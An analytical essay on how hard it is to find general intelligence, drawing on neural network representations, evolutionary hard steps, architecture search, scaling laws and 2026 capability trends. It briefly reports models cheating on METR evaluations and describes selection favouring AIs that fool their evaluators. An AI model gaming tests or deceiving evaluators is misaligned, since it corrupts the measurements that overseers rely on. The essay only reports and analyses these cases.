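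Pictures of each neuron's activity show how the two networks differ. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. The trained network is a patchwork that becomes symmetrical only at the final layer, and changing its weights one at a time produced meaningless distortions.

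Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation *fractured* and *entangled*. It is fractured because the network stores what should be one idea, such as the shape of both halves of the face, in several unconnected pieces. It is entangled because things that should be separate interfere with each other. The researchers call the trained skull an "imposter" and worry that large AI models could have "imposter intelligence".

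The comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Picbreeder's visitors chose which pictures to keep, and people tend to like symmetry. Its program also started with small networks and gradually added to them. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the same kind of program tried to copy Picbreeder images without human guidance. Its networks were more bloated than the originals, which suggests that aiming at a fixed target is part of the problem.

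The trained network also had only one picture to learn, so it gained nothing by storing symmetry in a reusable form. A network that had to draw millions of faces might benefit from doing so. Kumar and colleagues accept this possibility and suggest testing it in a future experiment. *What cognitive science can learn from AI*, a blog post by an AI researcher, argues more generally that larger and richer training can fundamentally change how a system learns. The best solution to a toy problem may therefore not be the best one at scale.

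### Are large models fractured too?

Kumar and colleagues offer some hints that they are. When they asked GPT-3 to add up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it correctly answered nine in all three attempts. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it incorrectly answered ten every time. They attribute the difference to the model having separate procedures for adding different kinds of object. GPT-4 gets both questions right. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers in a list but made mistakes when doing the same with the words of a sentence.

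These tests are weak because each task was attempted only three times. The tasks also differ in more than the type of item. Replacing "I" with "you" in a sentence makes it tempting to change "am" to "are" as well, while changing one number in a list gives no similar reason to change another. Kumar and colleagues would count this link between the words as entanglement, but a person in a hurry might also change the verb by mistake.

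They also argue that the fracture may remain even after such errors disappear in newer models, because better training can cover up the gaps. The skull shows that this is possible. But if errors count as evidence of fracture and correct answers don't count against it, we can't settle the question from behaviour, so researchers have to look inside the models.

Some flawed systems have passed for general ones. A model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello learned to represent the state of the board, which seemed to show that it understood the game. Researchers later found that it relied on many narrow rules, including one that applied only when a player had just moved to one particular square and two others were occupied. Another team found that Anthropic's model Claude added 36 and 59 partly by combining rough estimates.

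More recent evidence is mixed. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on data generated by five hidden processes. The network saw only a single symbol for each combination of the processes' outputs. Tracking all the combinations together would take 3^5 − 1 = 242 dimensions, or independent quantities, while tracking each process separately would take only 5 × 2 = 10.

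The networks used about ten, even when they had room for all 242. When Shai and colleagues made the processes depend on each other, the networks still began by treating them as separate, even though this made their predictions worse. So training by gradient descent doesn't always entangle things that should be separate, and here it was biased towards keeping them apart. But the data were artificial and the networks small, so this result, like the skull, is hard to extend to large models.

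It is also weak evidence about fracture, since a network could keep different ideas apart and still store the same idea twice. Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, found that language models can store versions of the same idea separately instead of learning one shared concept. This can happen when the training data contains the same fact in English and Swahili, or the same function in two programming languages. Large models may therefore be fractured in some places without being as disorganised as the trained skull.

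### Does it matter what is inside?

One reply is that a system which does the tasks is general in the only sense that matters. On this view, if a network's picture of a skull looks right, it doesn't matter how the network drew it. This fits the definition of general intelligence as the ability to do most intellectual tasks, regardless of how a system does them. ARC Prize also defines AGI by what a system can do. Its definition requires a system to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

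Kumar and colleagues answer that the organisation of a network affects what it can do next. A network that has stored symmetry as a single idea can easily produce a new symmetrical face, while one that has learned each half separately has to change both halves. They compare this to two students who excel at a maths olympiad, only one of whom goes on to discover anything new.

This is a reasonable answer, but anyone who gives it accepts the main point of the reply. Discovering new mathematics and learning a new skill are also things a system does, so researchers can test them. If fracture makes a system bad at unfamiliar tasks, a broad enough set of tests should reveal that weakness. If fracture never affects anything the system does, including how well it learns, it gives us no reason to deny that the system is general.

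The reply works only for a system that can do most intellectual tasks. Researchers see a system do the tasks in their tests and have to infer whether it can do the rest. People usually make the same inference about each other safely, because anyone who can play chess well can almost certainly also count. AI systems have a less predictable mixture of strengths and weaknesses, so success on one task is weaker evidence of success on another.

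### After a false pass

Researchers who mistake a flawed system for a general one can still find general intelligence later if they keep looking. In the example with 100,000 candidates, 5,094 systems pass the first test and 99 of them are general. If researchers then examine each of these closely enough to learn whether it is general, they will examine about 51 systems for every general one they find. Without the test, they would have to examine 1,000. The test cuts the work by a factor of almost 20, even though about 98% of the systems that pass it are not general.

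If they instead stop at the first system that passes, there is a 98% chance that it is flawed. But AI developers have little reason to stop there, because their customers will notice what a system can't do and their rivals will try to build a better one. Evaluators haven't stopped either. ARC Prize responded to Astra's score by working on what its next tests should measure, including open-ended innovation.

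A false pass would more likely divert the search. OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can affect research priorities as well as misrepresent what models can do. The experiments with self-modifying coding agents, for instance, used scores on versions of SWE-bench to decide which agents to build on. If some of those tests reward guessing what will be marked correct, the search will favour agents that guess well.

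Fracture could make a flawed approach hard to correct. Kumar and colleagues think that a network which learns things in the wrong order may need a lot of data or computing power to reorganise itself later, if it can do so at all. Developers might then have to start again with a different method. Kumar and colleagues suggest that more data, different architectures or more open-ended training might reduce the problem, and they don't conclude that current methods must fail. However, they say there is no established way yet to train large models by open-ended search.

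The delay would depend on how long the mistake went unnoticed. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Verified 18 months after publishing it, and withdrew its support for the replacement within months. A mistake about general intelligence could last longer, because researchers find it much harder to agree on whether a system is generally intelligent than on whether a program works.

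## What does the evolution of human intelligence show about the difficulty?

Evolution found general intelligence without anyone guiding it, so a search can succeed. That success is only weak evidence that the search is easy, because people would observe it even if it had been very unlikely.

### If evolution could do it

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have both used human evolution to argue that human-level AI is feasible. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes Chalmers's argument that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without a miracle, and that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Moravec draws a comparison with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before anyone built an aeroplane.

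This existence argument is a good reply to the claim that no physical process could produce general intelligence, but a weaker reply to the claim that engineers will fail to find it, because evolution has done other things that engineers can't. For instance, bacteria build copies of themselves from simple chemicals, and nobody has built a machine that does this.

The argument therefore needs a premise about how good engineers are at searching. Shulman and Bostrom point out that support for this premise must come from somewhere other than evolution, and that anyone optimistic enough about engineers wouldn't need the evolutionary argument at all. The argument also needs the premise that evolution did not depend on extraordinary luck.

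### Only the successes have observers

Shulman and Bostrom compare two scenarios. In the first, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent beings. In the second, workable designs are so rare that only 1 in 10^1000 planets with life produces intelligent beings. In both scenarios, all the beings who ask how they got here will find that evolution produced intelligence on their planet. This is an *observation selection effect*, a distortion that arises because only worlds containing observers are observed.

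Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and puts ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You are in one of the rooms and learn that its number is between 1 and 10. Under the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from the people in the rooms. Everyone has a low number after heads, but only 1% do after tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. The *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA) adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more people in them. Before you learn your room number, tails is then 100 times as likely as heads, and the low number brings the odds back to even.

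SIA strongly supports the existence argument. If the two scenarios about evolution start out equally likely, the easy one becomes about 10^1000 times as likely as the hard one, because it produces that many times more planets with observers like us. This would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. But SIA also has consequences that are hard to accept. For example, anyone who gives even a small chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one.

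Under SSA, the existence of people doesn't favour either scenario, at least if we compare ourselves with all evolved intelligent beings, because every one of them comes from a planet where evolution produced intelligence. We then have to look at facts that could have been different, such as when the main steps in human evolution happened and how clever other animals became.

### Improbable steps and when they happen

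In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter argued from the timing of our evolution that beings like us are very rare. People appeared when Earth was about 4.5 billion years old, and the brightening sun will probably end complex life here in another billion years or so. Evolution determined how long we took to appear, and the physics of the sun determines how long Earth stays habitable, so there is no obvious reason for the two periods to be similar. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. But if it usually takes far longer than a planet stays habitable, it never evolves on most planets, and in the few cases where it does, it has to evolve in the time available.

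He proposed that our ancestors had passed through one or more *hard steps*. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines a hard step as one that is "against the odds within the allowed time."

The economist Robin Hanson explains their timing with an example about picking locks, simplified here. Suppose a burglar has one hour to open a lock by guessing at random, and the lock would take 100 hours on average. About 1% of burglars succeed. Their lucky guess is about equally likely to come at any moment in the hour, so they take about half an hour on average. If the lock would take a million hours, only about one burglar in a million succeeds, but the successful ones still take about half an hour. With several such locks in a row, the successful burglars spend about the same time on each lock, on average, and have about that much time left at the end.

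The same mathematics applies to a planet. If it is habitable for T years and n hard steps all happen in that time, the average time left after the last step is T/(n + 1). The chance that the last step happens before time t is (t/T)^n. Suppose that Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in total and has 1.1 billion years left:

| Hard steps | Average time left after the last one | Chance of having at least 1.1 billion years left |
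|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 billion years | 80% |
| 4 | 1.1 billion years | 41% |
| 7 | 690 million years | 21% |
| 20 | 260 million years | 1.2% |
| 100 | 54 million years | 1 in 5 billion |

On this model, human evolution could have included a handful of hard steps but not hundreds. The limit is somewhat looser if catastrophes can undo a step, though Shulman and Bostrom think this makes little difference at plausible rates of catastrophe.

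The model limits the number of hard steps, but not how hard each one was. A step that happens on 1 planet in 10^1000 would leave the same pattern as one that happens on 1 in 100. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the expected times for the main transitions probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude. The estimate starts from uninformative priors, which spread probability over a very wide range of possible times. The fossil record can count against very short times but hardly against very long ones, so the estimate depends a good deal on how much probability the priors gave to long times.

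### Was Earth just slow?

Earth scientists can think of several reasons why an easy process would have taken so long on Earth, although Carter could think of none in particular. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) propose in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that there were no hard steps, and that evolution had to wait for the planet to change.

The five most popular candidates for improbable steps in the evolution of human intelligence are the origin of life, photosynthesis that produces oxygen, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The main reason for thinking them improbable is that each seems to have arisen only once. But some may have arisen more than once without leaving a trace. Plants and algae get their ability to photosynthesise from a bacterium that one of their ancestors captured over a billion years ago, and biologists long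 treated this capture as unique. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had captured a different bacterium about 100 million years ago. Biologists know of only three species descended from that event. If it had happened much earlier and those species had died out, nobody would know about it.

The first success can also prevent a second. For example, life that arose a second time would have had to compete with existing life, and oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the conditions in which life began.

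Oxygen may explain the delay, since people need air with at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level. According to Mills and colleagues, Earth has reliably had that much only for roughly the past 400 million years, about 9% of its history. Humans therefore appeared fairly soon after they could have survived here. Mills and colleagues present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have refuted it.

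In his reply, *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson accepts that any particular step might have had to wait for the right environment. But he thinks it would then be a remarkable coincidence that the gaps between the steps are roughly equal to one another and to the time Earth has left. He also argues that if intelligent life evolves easily, something else must explain why we see no sign of it elsewhere.

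The equal gaps are weaker evidence than they seem. The hard-steps model predicts equal gaps only on average over many planets, and the gaps on any one planet should be quite uneven. With four gaps, the longest should take up about 52% of the total on average and the shortest about 6%. The gaps between the five candidates differ only by a factor of two or three, so they are more regular than the model predicts. Some researchers have also used even spacing to judge whether something counts as a hard step, which makes it less surprising that the surviving candidates are evenly spaced. The match with the time left is harder to explain away, although estimates of that time range from 1 to 1.9 billion years.

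Both sides could be partly right. The Earth scientist Andrew Watson keeps the hard steps but adds periods after some of them when the next one can't happen, because the planet isn't ready. In *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, the expected time of the last step is

(nT + Δ) / (n + 1),

where Δ is the total delay. With the figures in the table above and no delay, the time Earth has left fits best with four hard steps. With a delay of 1.5 billion years, which is Watson's rough figure, it fits best with two or three. Observations of distant planets may eventually help to settle the matter. Watson told Nautilus, for *We Might Not Be So Strange* (2025), that if he is right, astronomers will find only atmospheres like that of the early Earth, before it had much oxygen. If Mills and colleagues are right, there is a good chance of finding more modern ones.

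For AI, which steps were hard matters more than how many there were. Four of the five candidate hard steps happened before any animal had a brain, and engineers who already have computers don't need to reinvent photosynthesis or the cell. The origin of life could have been extremely improbable, and intelligence could still have evolved easily from simple nervous systems.

### Octopuses and crows

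The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago. It was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools to catch insects and deceive other birds to protect their food stores. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube, without training. Elephants and dolphins also developed complex cognition separately from our line.

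Observers will always find intelligence among their own ancestors, however unlikely it was to evolve, but that doesn't explain why octopuses evolved it separately. If the step from a simple nervous system to learning, memory and tool use required enormous luck, it would probably not have happened several times on one planet. The fact that it did is fairly strong evidence that this step was not very hard.

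The evidence from clever animals has limits, which Shulman set out in slides published by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk. It is consistent with human-level intelligence being easy to evolve from a simple nervous system, but also with a hard step between these animals and us. The worm-like ancestor may also have had an unusual nervous system that was easy to extend, in which case all its clever descendants benefited from the same luck.

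Shared ancestry can hide how unlikely an early step in evolution was. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages and differ greatly in structure, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, inherited from a common ancestor. If opsins had been extraordinarily unlikely to evolve, we couldn't learn that from the number of times eyes have evolved since. The same could be true of neurons. Clever animals also all evolved on Earth, so we can't learn from their separate origins how lucky Earth was in its geology or its position in the solar system.

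An octopus's or a crow's brain may also have a design that can't be extended to human-level thought, much as a chess program can't easily be extended to do other things. The fact that no other living species has reached our level is only weak evidence that the last part of our evolution was hard. Shulman and Bostrom note that humans have driven many species extinct and taken the role of main tool-user, so the first species to reach this level may usually prevent a second. Mills and colleagues add that most of the abilities behind human technology exist to some degree in other animals, and that Neanderthals may have had human-like intelligence before they disappeared.

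### A lucky step among the apes

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six million years ago. Hard steps are usually hundreds of millions of years apart, so two in so short a time would be very surprising. If there were seven hard steps and the last one produced human intelligence, the chance that any of the other six also fell in the past six million years is about 0.8%. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there was at most one hard step in this period. Anyone who could build a machine with a chimpanzee's intelligence would then have at most one hard step left to reproduce, though that step could be extremely improbable.

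Squark thinks evolution produced human intelligence through exactly one stroke of luck. *Computation complexity of AGI design* divides it into two modules. Natural selection can improve the easy module, E, in the ordinary way. The hard module, H, contains most of the complexity, and evolution could find it only by luck.

On this account, our ape-like ancestors had an early version of E and, in place of H, a crude rule of thumb that worked for many problems in a narrow domain. Then H appeared "out of the blue" and replaced the rule of thumb. Natural selection quickly adapted E to use H, producing *Homo sapiens*. This would explain how such rapid change could have followed a very unlikely step.

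Squark also suggests a test of the idea. If H depended on another trait that had appeared only shortly before, it would be suspicious for such an improbable step to follow so soon. The best candidate Squark could think of was hands, which the post dates to about 100 million years ago. Squark expects Earth to lose its trees in about 600 million years, so H had a window of roughly 700 million years. The chance that it would appear in the first 100 million is one in seven, which is too high to count for much against the idea.

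The timing thus fits Squark's account, but it fits equally well if there was no lucky step. Ordinary selection could have enlarged and adapted an ape's brain over six million years without H. Nobody has identified a part of the brain, or a set of genes, that behaves as H should. One commenter argued that chimpanzees already have self-awareness, problem-solving and some understanding of other minds, so any hard step must have come earlier. Squark replied that its location was uncertain. But moving it back far enough conflicts with the evidence from crows and octopuses, unless the lucky step had already happened in their common ancestor with us.

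Squark later called the post's treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified", after another commenter pointed out Shulman and Bostrom's paper.

### How much computing did evolution do?

If evolution wasn't especially lucky, engineers could in principle produce general intelligence by running a similar process on a big enough computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate how big that computer would have to be.

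They start with about 10^19 insects alive at any time and assume each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, for a total of 10^24. They multiply this by ten to allow for other animals. A very simple model of a neuron needs about 1,000 operations per simulated second, so simulating all these neurons in real time would take 10^28 operations per second. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would take a billion times as many, or 10^37. They put the range at 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, depending on how detailed the neuron model is, although the inputs they list give a lower end nearer 10^34. In 2012, the fastest supercomputer performed 10^16 operations per second.

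Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made a similar estimate in a 2020 report that used biological comparisons to forecast AI. She put the computation done by nervous systems, from the first animals with neurons to humans, at about 10^41 operations. This assumes that most of those animals had brains about as simple as a roundworm's, and that a computer could match such a brain with a modest number of operations. The estimate was one of several reference points in her forecast, and she gave it a weight of only 10%.

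The research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, which makes it one of the largest training runs with a public estimate. Cotra's figure is about 200 trillion times larger.

An engineer would probably need far less computation than evolution used. Intelligence was not the target of natural selection, which often worked against it because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Much of the selection was for other things, such as success in the contest between parasites and immune systems, and the same fatal mutations kept recurring. An engineer could select directly for intelligence, use a graded series of tests and skip most of each simulated animal's life. Shulman and Bostrom think this could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and see no good way to tell which. Those reductions would bring Cotra's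 figure down to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 operations. The first is far beyond any existing computer, while a laptop could do the last in a day.

The estimate is therefore at most a rough guide to the upper limit, and selection effects mean that it could be too low. It counts only the computation done on Earth, where evolution succeeded. If only one in a million similar planets gets from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, an engineer repeating the process should expect to simulate about a million planets, which raises Cotra's figure to 10^47. In Shulman and Bostrom's hard scenario, where the odds are 1 in 10^1000, no amount of computing power would be enough if the improbable part of the process was one the engineer had to repeat. The figure also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings.

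### Engineers can look at the answer

Engineers don't have to search as evolution did, though all these estimates assume that they would. Aeroplane designers, for example, studied how wings produce lift and built wings that don't flap. Even programs that imitate evolution usually start from parts that people have designed.

Engineers can also examine a working example of intelligence, which evolution never could. One of Squark's commenters pointed out that evolution may have needed to get lucky only once, but the human genome now builds intelligent brains repeatedly, from a few tens of thousands of genes. Even if finding that genome was a fluke, studying how it builds a brain could let engineers design intelligence much faster than evolution did.

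Squark accepts this and expects people to reverse-engineer the brain instead of designing AGI from scratch. They could then copy or simulate H and write a better version of E to go with it. So even if Squark is right that evolution was lucky, people may still be able to build general intelligence.

How much the human example helps engineers depends on how well they understand it. A genome works inside a living cell, and the brain it builds then spends years learning from other people. Nobody knows in any detail how that process produces a mind. However, engineers can use part of the brain's design without understanding all of it. Artificial neural networks borrow the idea of many simple units whose connections change with experience, but they leave out most of what biologists know about real neurons.

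## How do AI developers search, and what has the search found so far?

AI developers search in three ways at once. People choose architectures, training data and training goals, training adjusts a network's weights, and AI agents have begun to propose methods of their own. For years, these searches have produced models with steadily higher test scores, although people disagree about whether any model is generally intelligent.

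Each search follows a different signal. Training follows the slope of the network's error. People choosing an architecture have no such slope, so they have to train a network with the new architecture and compare its scores with the old one's. This is slow and expensive, so they try most ideas on small networks first. They also rely on published research and on hunches about why earlier designs worked. An AI agent that proposes methods draws on the papers and code that its language model was trained on, then runs its proposals and keeps those that score well.

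The searches also limit one another. Training can reach only the networks that the chosen architecture allows, so if none of those is generally intelligent, more training won't help. People also decide which AI-made designs get more computing power, and how they decide affects what the search finds. Harris shows that if AIs gain computing power both by being capable and by fooling their evaluators, the process will select for both traits. He suggests judging designs by their performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human opinion.

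### A region where researchers tried every design

In *architecture search*, a program chooses a neural network's architecture. Nobody can try every possible architecture, but Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) tried every one in a small region in *NAS-Bench-101*.

Ying and colleagues' networks sorted small photographs into ten categories, such as cats and lorries. Each network repeated a block called a cell, and only the cell varied between networks. A cell had an input, an output and up to five operations in between, with at most nine connections. Each operation was one of three standard ways of processing an image. There are about 510 million ways to write down such a cell, but most are invalid or describe the same network as another. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives the number of distinct designs as 423,624. The team trained each design three times at each of four training lengths,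 which took over 100 years of processor time.

Most of the designs turned out to be good:

| Design | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 10% |
| Most designs in the region | Over 90% |
| Cell modelled on Inception, designed by people | 92.95% |
| Cell modelled on ResNet, designed by people | 93.12% |
| Best design in the region | 94.32% |

The best designs are rare. Someone who picked one of the 510 million descriptions at random would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of getting the best design or one of the 11 others that did about as well. But a distinct design picked at random will probably be within about four percentage points of the best. The rarity of the best designs therefore matters only if nearly the best isn't good enough. Nearly the best is usually good enough for sorting photographs, but nobody knows whether the same is true of general intelligence,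 or whether a design would fail completely unless every part of it were right.

Ying and colleagues also compared ways of searching the region, running each method 500 times. The simplest, random search, tries designs at random and keeps the best. Three other methods began to do better after about 25 designs. One imitated evolution, and two used past results to predict which designs would do well. All three matched random search's final result about five times faster and then kept improving. Another method based on such predictions did no better than random search.

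The successful methods worked because similar designs had similar accuracy. Ying and colleagues counted the changes needed to turn one design into another, such as adding or removing a connection or replacing an operation. Designs up to about six changes apart tended to have related scores, and 35% of the 510 million descriptions were within six changes of a top design. A search that makes small changes could therefore reach a top design from many starting points.

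Some search methods tried to save time by training many designs briefly and dropping the worst. They gained less than such methods usually do, because a design's rank after brief training poorly predicted its rank after full training. Researchers who try ideas on small or briefly trained networks risk being misled in a similar way.

Results from this region can't show that good designs are common among all possible AI designs, because experts built the region. They set its limits to include cells like those in ResNet and Inception, two successful designs that people had already found. They also fixed the rest of the network and chose training settings that suited a sample of the cells.

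The region also leaves out important designs. All its networks are convolutional, so no search within it could have found the transformer, which had been introduced in 2017. Ying and colleagues checked whether their comparison of search methods depended on the region's size. Random search and two evolutionary methods ranked in the same order in a subset of about 64,500 designs as in the whole region. But the whole region is less than seven times as large as the subset, which is a tiny increase compared with going from the region to the space of all AI designs.

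The experiment shows that people can mark out a region where good designs are common and searching by small changes works. Searching such a region is closer to what AI developers do than drawing programs at random, since they mostly start from designs that already work.

### Scaling laws

With a transformer, developers can predict some of the benefit of making a network bigger before they build it. A *scaling law* is a formula that relates a model's error to its size and the amount of data used to train it. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this one to the results of over 400 language models:

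L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and L is the average error in predicting the next token. A model with error L is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between e^L equally likely tokens, where e is about 2.718.

The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so increasing both tenfold takes a hundred times as much:

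| Weights | Training tokens | Relative computation | Predicted error | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1 | 2.18 | 8.9 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 100 | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 10,000 | 1.81 | 6.1 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.75 | 5.8 |

Each hundredfold increase in computation reduces the error by about half as much as the previous one. The error never falls below 1.69, which is equivalent to guessing among about 5.4 equally likely tokens, because nobody can perfectly predict what a person will write next. Other researchers have fitted somewhat different constants to the same data, so the figures in the table are approximate.

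A formula like this greatly helps a search. A company can train several small models with each of two architectures, fit a curve to each set of results, and spend its money on the architecture whose curve predicts the lower error at full size. People have no slope to follow when they choose an architecture, and these predictions partly make up for that.

But the formula predicts only the error on text, not which tasks a model with an error of 1.81 will be able to do. It also describes only one family of architectures, trained in one way, so it doesn't show whether a different design would do better. Nor does it show whether any model on the curve would have general intelligence. If predicting text is the wrong way to reach general intelligence, as Bender and Koller suspect, a scaling law would still accurately forecast how fast developers will get better at predicting text.

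### The trend to late 2026

The tests researchers use to measure AI models keep becoming too easy for newer models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses this by combining many tests into a single scale. According to Epoch AI, the index uses at least four scores for each model, drawn from over three dozen tests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 on this scale, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150.

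Epoch AI finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI also finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first of these models in September 2024. One of those early models, o1-mini, scored 136.6. Two years of growth at 14 points a year would bring that to about 165, close to the 166 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored in September 2026.

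A single number can hide uneven progress. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* divides the index by subject. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

METR's 50% time horizon for software tasks has risen similarly. In January 2026, METR put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released 29 months later. That is about six doublings, or one every five months. METR later corrected its figures for recent models down by up to 20%, which hardly changes this rate. The doubling time has also been getting shorter. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at around 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025.

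The measurements then became less reliable. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but it considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Cheating by models such as GPT-5.6 Sol also made horizons harder to measure. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. For the second half of 2026, we therefore have good evidence that the horizon is long but poor evidence of how fast it is growing.

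Some people doubt that we can learn much about real work from these measures. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that a test needs tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that such tasks are tidier than most of what people do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. The tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

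Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, offers more evidence for this. She gave six models tasks from the work of Epoch's staff. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Both studies are about how far the models have come, and neither suggests that progress has stopped. Naam himself calls the models' abilities impressive.

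### What a steady rise rules out

The best test scores are still rising, so the search isn't yet stuck at a local optimum, at least in the abilities that the tests measure. This is evidence against the strongest version of the third premise, in which misleading signals have already trapped AI developers.

The trend in AI so far doesn't rule out a later plateau. In the trap function, the score also rises at every step until the climb ends, usually short of the best string. A climber who looked only at past scores would have no warning. Progress in AI could end the same way, with systems that are excellent at everything on the tests but can't handle the rest of what people do. The index doesn't show how close such a plateau is, because nobody knows what score a generally intelligent system would get.

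Progress might also slow because developers run out of money or good ideas. Epoch AI combines scores with data on computation to separate the gains due to more computing power in training from those due to better software. Companies can't multiply their spending every year forever, so if most of the gains came from spending, progress would probably slow within a few years. Gains from better methods could last longer, but nobody knows when the good ideas will run out.

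The trend has already continued through one change of method. The index began rising faster when reasoning models arrived in 2024. This suggests that developers can sometimes switch methods before the old one stops producing gains. But they kept the transformer and built on what they had, so this gives us less reason to think they could keep making progress if they had to abandon the transformer altogether.

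### AI agents that design AI

If AI agents take over the search for new methods, they might find designs that people have missed. *When AI Designs AI* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how far today's agents stray from what people have already done.

The researchers chose six tasks, including identifying birds in photographs, recognising emotions in written comments and forecasting the weather. They collected 327 published methods for these tasks and divided each method into parts, such as how it prepares its data and how it combines several predictions. They could then measure the distance between two methods by counting the parts where they differ, so two methods that differ only in how they prepare their data are one apart.

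Six agents, built on models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, tried each task both with and without a collection of the human papers and code, for a total of 72 combinations. In each, the agent had up to 24 hours on one graphics processor and could submit up to ten solutions.

The agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of the 72 combinations. Eight of those were on recognising emotions, one on birds and one on weather. On another task, a time-series forecast, the best agent's error was 35% higher than the best human method's.

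Most of the agents' designs were similar to human methods. About 45% made the same choice as some human method for every part, and another 28% differed from the nearest one in a single part. Only 3.2% (23 solutions) didn't fit the division into parts, and none of them scored in the top quarter for its task. The agents also repeated ideas, producing a median of only 3.5 different designs in up to ten attempts.

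Yang and colleagues summarise this by saying that 96.8% of the agents' methods fall within the design spaces of human methods. This figure understates how often the agents did something new. When an agent made a choice that no person had made, but that fitted an existing part, the researchers added it to the space and counted the method as inside. A better measure is the share of the agents' individual choices that had appeared in human methods, which was 95.3%. The study doesn't show that agents are less original than people, because the researchers built each space from human methods, so all of those methods fit inside by definition. Most published human methods are also small changes to earlier ones, and a fair comparison would measure how far each one departed from previous work.

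The agents also had good reason to start from methods known to succeed, because they were rewarded only for their scores and had a day to work. Unfamiliar designs usually did worse. MLEvolve strayed furthest from human methods, with 57% of its solutions differing from every human method in at least three parts, and it had the worst average rank of the six agents. On the weather task, however, the best solution differed from even the closest human method in three parts, and it beat the human record.

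The agents also seem to have been poor at using what people already know. Five of the six could search the internet, but they looked for existing methods in only 2 of 60 combinations. When the researchers supplied papers and code, the agents opened about 5% of them, and their scores improved in 20 of 36 comparisons and got worse in 15. They seem to have relied mainly on what their language models had learned in training. If so, they could improve by making better use of existing work, without any new ability.

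The argument about general intelligence depends largely on whether the missing designs are close to known ones. Agents like these could find general intelligence by trying many more combinations than people can, provided that recombining known parts is enough. If it requires a part that nobody has thought of, they would search faster than people but in the wrong region.

### How much faster is the search?

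Figures from inside Anthropic suggest that the search has already sped up a good deal. METR studied the company's internal work for 11 weeks before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of the ECI 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training computation, and attributes most of it to the use of AI in research.

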